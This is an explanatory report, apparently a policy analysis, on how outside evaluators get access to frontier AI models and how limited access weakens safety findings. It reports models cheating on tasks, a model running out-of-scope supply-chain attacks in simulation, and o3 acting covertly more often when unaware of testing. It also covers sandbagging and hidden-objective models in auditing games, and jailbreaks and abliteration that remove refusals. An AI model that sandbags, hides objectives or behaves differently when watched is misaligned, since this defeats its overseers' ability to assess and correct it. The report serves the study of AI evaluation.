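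Apollo Research also had early access. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol far less often mentioned being tested than GPT-5.5 did. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may notice them without writing that down, and evaluators cannot tell which from the chain of thought alone.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, ten days after Amodei had promised to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presents the model as the company's first release since Amodei's statement and names METR and Frontier Design among the external evaluators. METR tested the model under the older arrangement, through an API rather than as an embedded evaluator. It had access for 10 business days, half the European standard, and ran five tasks under an unpaid agreement (METR,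 2026). One task was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It said it had not set out to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and had not assessed the model's alignment.

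Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the model is still far from substituting for the company's researchers and that internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That may well be true, but readers could easily think METR had checked the determination itself, when METR had asked a looser question and called its evaluation preliminary.

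UK AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra is the strongest recent example of an evaluator getting a model without its safeguards. Under a voluntary agreement with OpenAI, AISI tested Astra before its public release with the cyber classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI gave the model a security test in a simulation to see whether it would attack targets outside the permitted scope. Astra completed a supply chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

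AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

AISI considered the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently because of them. AISI judged it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation, but could not establish that it would.

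AISI later gave GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, a harder task, again with safeguards disabled. The models had to take control of the research systems in a simulated company network, and AISI had not planted a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours.

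OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of the model and that the public version has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The results appeared two weeks after the model's release. AISI regards them as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and the test network had no human defenders.

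Because these runs take so long, short access windows are a more serious problem than they used to be. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. In that time, an evaluator could finish one 42-hour run but would have little time to correct a fault and start again. It could start many runs at once, but the same fault would then spoil all of them.

### Tests by a competitor

Rival developers have the staff, tools and computing power that many independent evaluators lack. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own alignment tests on each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. The models had already been released, so the exercise shows that competitors can cooperate on testing, but not that they will do so when a bad result could delay a launch.

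According to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, the two companies later came close to an agreement on further testing, which is still only a possible offer. A competitor has a commercial interest in the result, and the developer has good reason to withhold its most revealing information from a rival. Such tests would therefore be a useful supplement to independent tests but a poor substitute for them.

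### Refusal, delay and logistics

Outright refusals of access are hard to find in the record, which only partly supports reading every gap in access as a company hiding something. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4, but OpenAI's system card does not say whether ARC asked and OpenAI declined. The Future of Life Institute's indicator mentions no external testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which could mean that they turned evaluators away, never invited any, or did not report what they had done. Refusals are probably more common than the record shows, because a company that refuses access has no reason to announce it, and an evaluator who hopes for an invitation next time has a reason to keep quiet.

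Late access is better documented. Time reported that UK AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro after its public release and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before release. The developers therefore had less opportunity, or none, to act on a bad result before release. Developers can avoid most of this delay by planning the evaluation when they plan the launch, but not all of it, because a checkpoint sent early may differ from the model they release.

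Other problems are logistical. By one participant's account, Anthropic's early work with METR was difficult because Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that serve its models. The company struggled to keep the test model running with proper access controls, and the contacts on both sides kept changing. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max test, OpenAI's API lacked a setting for requesting several answers at once, so METR's software used more tokens per action, and METR raised the token budget to compensate. For infrastructure reasons, METR also could not run OpenAI's agent software on exactly the same tasks as its own, so the comparison between the two was approximate.

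Google and xAI let evaluators make more requests than customers could, but still capped the number. Z.ai reported no cap. A cap may reflect a shortage of computing power rather than a policy choice, but either way it limits how many times an evaluator can repeat a test.

Evaluators make mistakes too. A misconfigured router in AISI's simulated network gave the models a better starting position than intended. METR found seven broken or unclear tasks in its own suite, and removing them raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. More days with the model would help evaluators deal with errors, whoever caused them.

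### Promise and delivery

| Test | Promise or terms | What the evaluator received | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, GPT-4 | Early access through red teaming | Several early versions, no fine-tuning | Risky capabilities of the released version |
| Unnamed testers, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google explains how outsiders take part, if at all | A preview version, filters off, three to five weeks | The testers' own conclusions |
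| METR, GPT-5 | Deeper access where OpenAI finds it necessary | Reasoning traces and OpenAI's assurances, about three weeks | Whether the assurances were true |
| Apollo Research, Claude Opus 4.6 | A test before release | Two checkpoints, the first 12 days before launch | Everything: Apollo gave no formal assessment |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Deeper access where OpenAI finds it necessary | Final and "railfree" versions, raw chain of thought, questionnaire answers | A robust time horizon; hidden misbehaviour in internal use |
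| METR, Claude Opus 5.5 | Unpaid agreement to assess AI research ability | API access for 10 business days | Compliance with Anthropic's thresholds; alignment |
| UK AISI, GPT-6 Astra | Voluntary agreement on testing | Pre-release model, cyber classifiers off | Behaviour outside a simulation |

Few of these companies broke an explicit promise, mainly because they had promised so little. The most common problem was that evaluators had too little time. They also often tested a version that the company later changed, and they had to accept its statements about training without seeing the supporting records. Access to versions without safeguards has improved a good deal since 2023, and some evaluators can now read the raw chain of thought. None of the tests in the table is known to have included access to a model's internals. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the hardest remaining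 questions are about what happens inside the company, which evaluators cannot see through an API.

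## How does limited access weaken an evaluation's result?

An evaluator can still learn something from a week with an early checkpoint that has its filters on and its chain of thought hidden. Most such limits on access make a model look safer than it is, though a few can make it look more dangerous and some can do either. A reader who knows the likely direction of the error can often still use the result.

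### Scores that come out too low

Although a test can prove that a model has an ability, it can hardly prove that the model lacks one, because a failure may result from the evaluator using a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little computing power. A score from such weak elicitation is therefore only a lower bound on the model's ability, and the score alone doesn't show how much greater the true ability is.

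Refusals and filters lower scores further. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, refuses half of all requests, and has a filter that blocks 80% of the answers it does give. If these effects are independent, an evaluator using the public product records a score of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 6%. That score fairly describes the product in ordinary use, but it is a mistake to present it as evidence of the model's ability, because someone who gets past the safeguards has a model that scores 60%. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Anyone who can fine-tune the model may therefore need little effort to raise its score from 6% to 60%.

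Testing a helpful-only model removes most of the error that refusals cause, but perhaps not all of it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained several models to stop refusing harmful requests. The models then refused almost nothing, but their scores on most tests also fell. A developer that removes refusals carelessly could give the evaluator a model that answers everything but performs worse than the original, and the evaluator would again underestimate the original.

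Too little access can also produce scores that are too high. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with more time and context can rerun tests and avoid overstating a danger. METR's highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol counted cheating as success and would have overstated the danger if METR had published it alone.

### Results for a different system

A result that is correct for an earlier checkpoint may understate or overstate the risks of the released model. The developer may add abilities before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, or fix a fault, as Anthropic said it did with Claude Opus 4.

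An evaluator can test the right weights and still not test the system people use, because the developer may have changed what surrounds the model. Brundage and colleagues call such changes "configuration drift". Examples include a new system prompt, a different filter, added memory, or new rules for deciding which model answers which request. Giving a model a new tool can make misuse much easier, even if the model itself is unchanged.

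They also warn of "portfolio blindness". A developer runs many models at once, including internal research models, previews for partners and versions for particular customers. An evaluator may be right that the best-known product is well controlled while a riskier version runs elsewhere in the company.

### Models that recognise the test

An evaluator who can't see a model's chain of thought can easily miss sandbagging and evaluation awareness, both of which make the model look safer than it is. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

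Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to measure how awareness of a test affects its behaviour. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that awareness of a test changes behaviour, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves rather than only observing a correlation. Based on the first pair of figures, an evaluator who tested only the unedited model would have underestimated by almost half how often o3 acts covertly when it lacks that awareness.

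Reading a model's chain of thought shows that it suspects a test only if it writes the suspicion down. Anthropic examined the activations of its model Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unwritten evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. Another Anthropic analysis, which turned activations into written explanations, found such signs 16% of the time when the model had not mentioned a test. The true rate is uncertain because these methods can misread activations, but an evaluator with only the text would have missed most of what Anthropic found.

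### Rare behaviour and short windows

Some failures are so rare that an evaluator needs thousands of runs to have a fair chance of seeing one. If a behaviour appears in a single run with probability p, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

P(seen at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour appears on average once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator has only a 9.5% chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 runs. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 runs. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives this number as n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that the behaviour appears in any one run.

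In practice the evaluator doesn't know p, the chance that the behaviour appears in a given run. After n clean runs, in which nothing bad happened, she wants to know how common the behaviour could still be. The usual answer is a 95% upper bound, the value of p at which n clean runs in a row would happen only 5% of the time. This is the same equation, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, now solved for p. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n.

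| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 behaviour would have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 0.3% |
| 100 | about 3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | about 0.03% | 63% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 95% |

A thousand test runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of one in 333 conversations. At that rate, a public service that handled a million such conversations a day would produce about 3,000 failures a day.

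The number of runs an evaluator can complete depends directly on access. If each run takes an hour and the developer's rate limit allows 50 at once, three days of continuous testing yields 3,600 runs and a 30% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs. In a week, the chance is 57%. In four weeks, roughly the 20 business days in the European Union's Code of Practice, the evaluator can complete 33,600 runs, and the chance reaches about 97%. Longer tasks allow far fewer runs. At the 42.6 hours that GPT-6 Astra typically needed to get through UK AISI's simulated network, the same four weeks allow about 750 runs. If none of them shows the behaviour, the upper bound on its rate is 0.4%.

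The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. The runs are often not independent, because evaluators use the same prompt many times. A thousand runs might consist of 100 prompts tried ten times each. If the outcome depends mostly on the prompt, the evaluator has closer to 100 independent runs, and the upper bound is nearer 3% than 0.3%.

Test results apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. This assumption can fail when users ask things that no tester thought of, or when the model detects that it is being tested. If a model behaves badly only when it detects no test, more testing time would not help, because even a million clean runs that it detects as tests would give no information about its behaviour elsewhere.

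*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small test. The method estimates the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so testers can extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. The forecasts worked for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry, across up to a thousand times as many queries as had been tested.

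This could help an evaluator who has only a few days. It doesn't remove the need for access, because very small probabilities are much easier to estimate with log-probabilities, which require grey-box access. The test queries must still resemble real ones.

### Experiments that varied the access

In an ordinary evaluation, nobody knows the right answer, so researchers can't tell how often evaluators are wrong. They get around this with auditing games, in which one group builds a flaw into a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is.

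*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, in which researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal that objective. They then had four teams with different access investigate the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective. This is encouraging, but with four teams it is hard to separate the effects of access and skill.

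Researchers from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran the game that Taylor and colleagues describe. The builders prepared five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers that underperformed unless a trigger appeared in the input. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on a set of hacking exercises. The builders had trained both to imitate a much smaller model, so their mistakes looked natural. The other three models were honest, but two had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, for example, and Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning.

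Three or four evaluators then tried to identify which models were sandbagging. They had the weights throughout, but the rules restricted how they could use them. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts, and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a pattern such as deception in a model's activations. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct solutions. The percentages in the table are the evaluators' stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

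| Model | Truth | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The evaluators classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Yew, which they suspected most, was a small, honest model that the builders had padded to look larger. The game's scoring probably encouraged them to exaggerate their confidence, but their mistakes are hard to dismiss.

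Fine-tuning exposed Cedar because one correct solution is usually too little to teach a model a new skill but can be enough to bring out a skill it already has. The evaluators had the access they needed to use the same method on Oak, but they ran out of time, so Oak went undetected. Fine-tuning would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points.

Fine-tuning also raised some honest models' scores. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a set of science questions, so the evaluators continued to suspect it of sandbagging. Fine-tuning was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. This matters less for a claim about ability, because an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do doesn't need to know why it scored lower before.

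The probes support the case for deep access less well. They correctly gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, but they also reacted to harmless double negatives. The evaluators therefore didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, and reached the wrong answer despite having deep access and a correct signal.

Some of the improvement between the phases could come from the extra 80 hours, because the same people examined the same models twice. The builders had also trained the underperformance directly into the models, which may make them easier to unlock than a model that decides for itself to sandbag. However, a model that reasons about that decision may leave traces in its chain of thought.

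Sheshadri and colleagues made the game repeatable by using an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, with up to ten guesses per investigation.

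With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box and raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In each, a second AI model wrote varied prompts, and the tool then used them in an unusual way, such as having the target continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant.

White-box tools did less well. On the easiest group of models to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. With one tool, which altered the models' activations to make them more honest, success fell to 22.3%, partly because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have. On the most difficult group, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

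These results reflect the abilities of one fairly small AI agent as well as the tools. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could use raw text continuation by itself, it never did. A skilled human team might get more out of white-box tools. The black-box tools that did best also go beyond an ordinary chat window, so an evaluator could still need the developer's permission to use them.

### Is black-box access enough?

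Casper and colleagues argued in January 2024 that querying a model and seeing only its outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit. A harmful answer proves that a failure exists, but without further assumptions, no finite number of harmless answers can prove that there are none. Evaluators cannot try every possible input, so they try the ones that occur to them. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

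Evaluators with access to a model's internals can search for faults in other ways. With gradients, they can calculate which changes to an input would make a harmful answer more likely. The resulting inputs often look like gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to think of. They can also alter activations directly, which may expose a fault even when they cannot find the input that triggers it.

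A model's internals can sometimes also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box evaluator can only collect conversations and look for flattery. A white-box evaluator can also test whether classifiers can recover the user's politics from the model's internal representations. If none can, the model would have little to base the flattery on, which is stronger evidence against flattery than many harmless conversations. However, the classifiers may fail because they are poor, not because the information is absent, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

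They also want "outside-the-box" access to the company's code, data, documentation and internal test results, which Charnock and colleagues call "information". An evaluator who knows what the company has already tested can spend her time testing other things.

Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who had used white-box methods on an open model and then tried the results on the closed ones. This example supports both sides of the debate over white-box access, because the methods were clearly valuable but the researchers did not need the internals of GPT-4 or Claude 2 to find the attacks.

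*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an audit because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system and works with any system design. For models that recognise tests, the experiment with o3 contradicts the paper's further claim that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. That claim was reasonable as a point against audits that rely on documents.

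In May 2026 Apollo Research and AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded, based their case for white-box access mainly on evaluation awareness, a model's internal sense that it is in a test. They argue that evaluators must now assume this awareness is always present and affects every black-box result. They want evaluators to have access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, and activations. Some companies can suppress evaluation awareness. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo and AVERI want outside evaluators to have the same control. More generally, they want evaluators to have whatever access the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can demonstrate that they don't need it.

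Both organisations work in the field that would gain this access, which doesn't make them wrong. A better objection is that their evidence supports some of the requests more strongly than others. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow, but it didn't require access to activations. Anthropic's experiments did, but the company's own researchers ran them on a model they knew well, and outsiders with a few weeks may do worse.

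Sceptics of white-box access can also point out that methods for reading a model's internals are immature, and the results of the two auditing games largely support this. But fine-tuning, which also requires more than black-box access, was the most effective method in the sandbagging game. Part of the disagreement is about labels, since Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box and Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box, but under either label the immaturity of probes is a poor reason to withhold it.

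It is also a better reason to avoid relying on probes than to forbid them. Researchers deliberately trained the flaws into the models in both games, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such flaws may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely. Learning how well these methods work on the latest models requires trying them on those models, and at present it is mostly the developers who do so.

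Another reply is that access should fit the claim, which seems right and settles much of the argument. For claims about safeguards or dangerous abilities, it isn't clear that access to activations would add much. For a claim that a model is well aligned, even crude evidence from the model's internals is worth having, because a deceptive model would behave well in the tests that an evaluator can run from outside. For most other claims, current evidence favours access to fine-tuning and the raw chain of thought over access to activations.

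### AI Assurance Levels

Most readers will not follow these distinctions and will read only that an outside organisation tested the model. They need to know how much confidence that deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Unlike Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels, AALs describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, and the higher AALs cover the whole company.

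| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could detect | What an auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions through an API, filters on or off, some internal information | Abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
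| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, safety cases, sample logs, staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
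| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements. METR's three-week test of GPT-5 was roughly at this level, since METR assumed OpenAI's assurances were true. The conclusion applies to one system and goes out of date quickly.

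At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's internal tests and check whether staff followed the release rules. They also look for a statistical signature in the public model's outputs to check that it matches the model they tested, which guards against some configuration drift. They still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that their samples are representative.

An AAL-3 auditor can examine any system or decision, and someone other than the company pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues concede that even this would not satisfy a very suspicious reader when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is meant for such readers, and its conclusions should hold even if a company with ample resources is trying to cheat. It is modeled on the verification of arms control treaties and could be used, for example, to check an AI safety agreement between the United States and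 China.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a baseline for the most capable AI systems, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. They also thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

The scale is useful because it makes auditors state their assumptions. But it ranks audits by access, duration and methods, and its levels have no measured error rates. Auditors at AAL-2 are supposed to use a model's internals to investigate sandbagging. The evaluators in the sandbagging game had the weights and 240 person-hours, and correctly classified two of five models. A real AAL-2 audit would last longer and include records and interviews, which might reveal that careless training had caused a model to underperform.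 They would help much less if a model had learned to hide its abilities without anyone at the company knowing.

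## What can outsiders test without the developer's permission?

Outsiders can gather evidence in three ways without a developer's permission. They can use the public product or its API, as any customer does. They can download a model's weights if the developer has published them. They can also study what deployed systems do in the world, for example by examining the records of a company that an AI agent has attacked. The table shows how each route applies to the four kinds of safety claim.

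| Kind of claim | Public product or API | Downloadable weights | Watching deployed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Shows what the product will help with; refusals hide the rest | Ability can be tested with the refusals trained away | Real misuse shows that an ability exists |
| Strength of safeguards | The best route, because the live filters are in place | Only the refusals trained into the model | Successful misuse counts against the claim |
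| The model's dispositions | Ordinary behaviour, often without the reasoning | Full reasoning and internals, but no view of the company's internal use | Incidents, usually without the reasoning behind them |
| Company practice | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Failures that reach the outside world |

### What published weights allow

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models show how much an outsider can do with weights alone. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the method in full. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with its weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran the model on cloud servers it controlled. It sent no queries to Z.ai's API or to other companies that host the model. CAISI finished on 8 July, 22 days after the release, and Z.ai could not cap CAISI's requests or delay the tests.

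An outsider who runs their own copy of a model may set it up badly and mistake the result for a weakness of the model. To guard against this, CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommends and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a graduate-level science test and a competition mathematics test. It also ran a compressed version of the model, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. Even leaving out a prompt that Z.ai supplies lowered the model's mathematics scores by 5–10%.

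CAISI had already published evaluations of three DeepSeek models in September 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that December and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed later in July. In the table, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, and ExploitBench is a test of attacks on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome.

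| Model | Tests | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks, with four US models for comparison | Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the US models 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Eight capability benchmarks; censorship in four languages | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1; agreed with 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
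| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind the leading US models |
| GLM-5.2 | Nine capability benchmarks; hijacking and safeguards | Overall ability similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025 |
| Kimi K3 | ExploitBench; an attack on a simulated company network | 32% on ExploitBench; completed the network attack in one of ten attempts |

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro comes closest to checking a developer's claim. DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) placed it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The disagreement seems to be about which tests to count rather than false scores, since CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on a public science test. V4 Pro did worse on several tests that DeepSeek's report did not include. One was PortBench,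 an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it, and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

Outside testing also did not support Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a public software test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%, but on PortBench the scores were 41.7% and 60.7%, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be well below even the older Opus 4.6. A private test like PortBench is useful here because a developer cannot have trained its model on the answers, by accident or on purpose, but outsiders cannot check the test itself.

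This disadvantage matters because CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to win. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results in September 2025, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results made clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI's best answer to the suspicion of bias is that it committed to its benchmarks before it had the results for V4 Pro. The weights are also public, so a sceptic with enough hardware can rerun the public tests.

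Another government body, UK AISI, tested the same two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short hacking tasks, V4 Pro matched a closed model that was five months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been a leader in hacking even then. These results don't contradict CAISI's figure of eight months, which covers five fields, but they show how much any single estimate of the gap depends on the choice of task.

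UK AISI also estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at the network attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten attempts with the cheaper model would cost about $12. Many outsiders are more likely to be held back by the lack of a good test than by the price of running the model.

Neither institute made full use of the weights. CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place, although it notes that anyone who hosts an open model can remove them by "abliteration", which alters the model so that it stops refusing. UK AISI made no special effort at elicitation and thinks it slightly underestimated the models. It found that the safeguards hardly interfered, and when V4 Pro refused a task, a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusal. An outsider could go further than either institute by fine-tuning the model on the tasks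 being tested.

Published weights are less useful for testing safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved building working attacks. CAISI tested the model without any filters Z.ai may add to its own service, and warns that tests through that service could turn out differently, especially for safeguards. Outsiders therefore have to test the product itself to check a claim about how well the company protects it.

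The comparisons with American models were also not fully independent. CAISI ran its capability tests on Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the companies' filters switched off, which an ordinary customer can't arrange. It ran the safeguard tests on the public versions of the closed models. A university could therefore try to repeat the safeguard comparison, but not the American half of the capability comparison.

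Outsiders may be able to test less of a model before its weights are released, as happened with Kimi K3. Moonshot AI released the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only selected tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. Their main finding, that Kimi K3 trails the leading American models, probably holds anyway because the gap was so large. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models averaged 76.2% on that test. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20.

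In the same comparison, GLM-5.2 scored about 24% on ExploitBench. It scored 21.4% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Settings or scoring may have changed between the two runs. An evaluator who has the weights knows which model she tested, but she still has to publish the rest of her set-up.

### Testing through the public product

The companies with the most capable models mostly don't release the weights, so an outsider who wants to test those models has to become a customer and accept the company's terms. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in their models, including jailbreaks. A company could sue a researcher or close their account without giving a reason, and some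 companies offered no appeal against a closure.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have reportedly suspended accounts during public-interest research. In one public case, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced existing works, and the company repeatedly suspended his account. Suspensions can cost researchers hundreds of dollars if the company gives no refund, and bans on a person's credit card or email address make it hard to open a new account. A researcher who uses the same account for other work may lose access for that work too.

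It is harder to say how often this stops research. Longpre and colleagues draw their evidence from informal discussions among themselves and people they work with, and they acknowledge that it leaves out anyone who gave up before starting. They also say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. The terms they reviewed date from 2024. But the effect they describe is plausible, because researchers may choose a safer topic even if they don't expect a lawsuit. Much of the outside testing they knew of was on Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers can run those models on their own computers, without an account that could be closed.

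Even a researcher who keeps her account may be unable to tell what she has tested. When a request fails, a filter may have blocked the question, the model may have refused it, or the interface may have cut off the answer. Companies often hide the model's reasoning, which might help her identify the cause. A company may also pass the question to another model. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI*, an opinion column, complains that Anthropic's Fable moves users who ask even simple biology questions to a less powerful model. That may be a sensible safeguard, and an outsider can test whether it works. But if she records the answers as Fable's, she will underestimate Fable's knowledge.

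Companies may also change a model between tests without notice, or withdraw it. If a chatbot refuses 70% of dangerous requests in March and 85% in May, the safeguards may have improved, or the company may have replaced the model. Researchers who download a model's weights don't have this problem, because the provider can't change or withdraw their copy.

Outsiders cannot test some models at all. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and OpenAI reserves GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions for a small group of testers. In CAISI's figures, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, while Opus 4.8, which anyone could use, scored 38.1%. Testing Opus 4.8 would therefore do little to show whether Anthropic had described the stronger model correctly.

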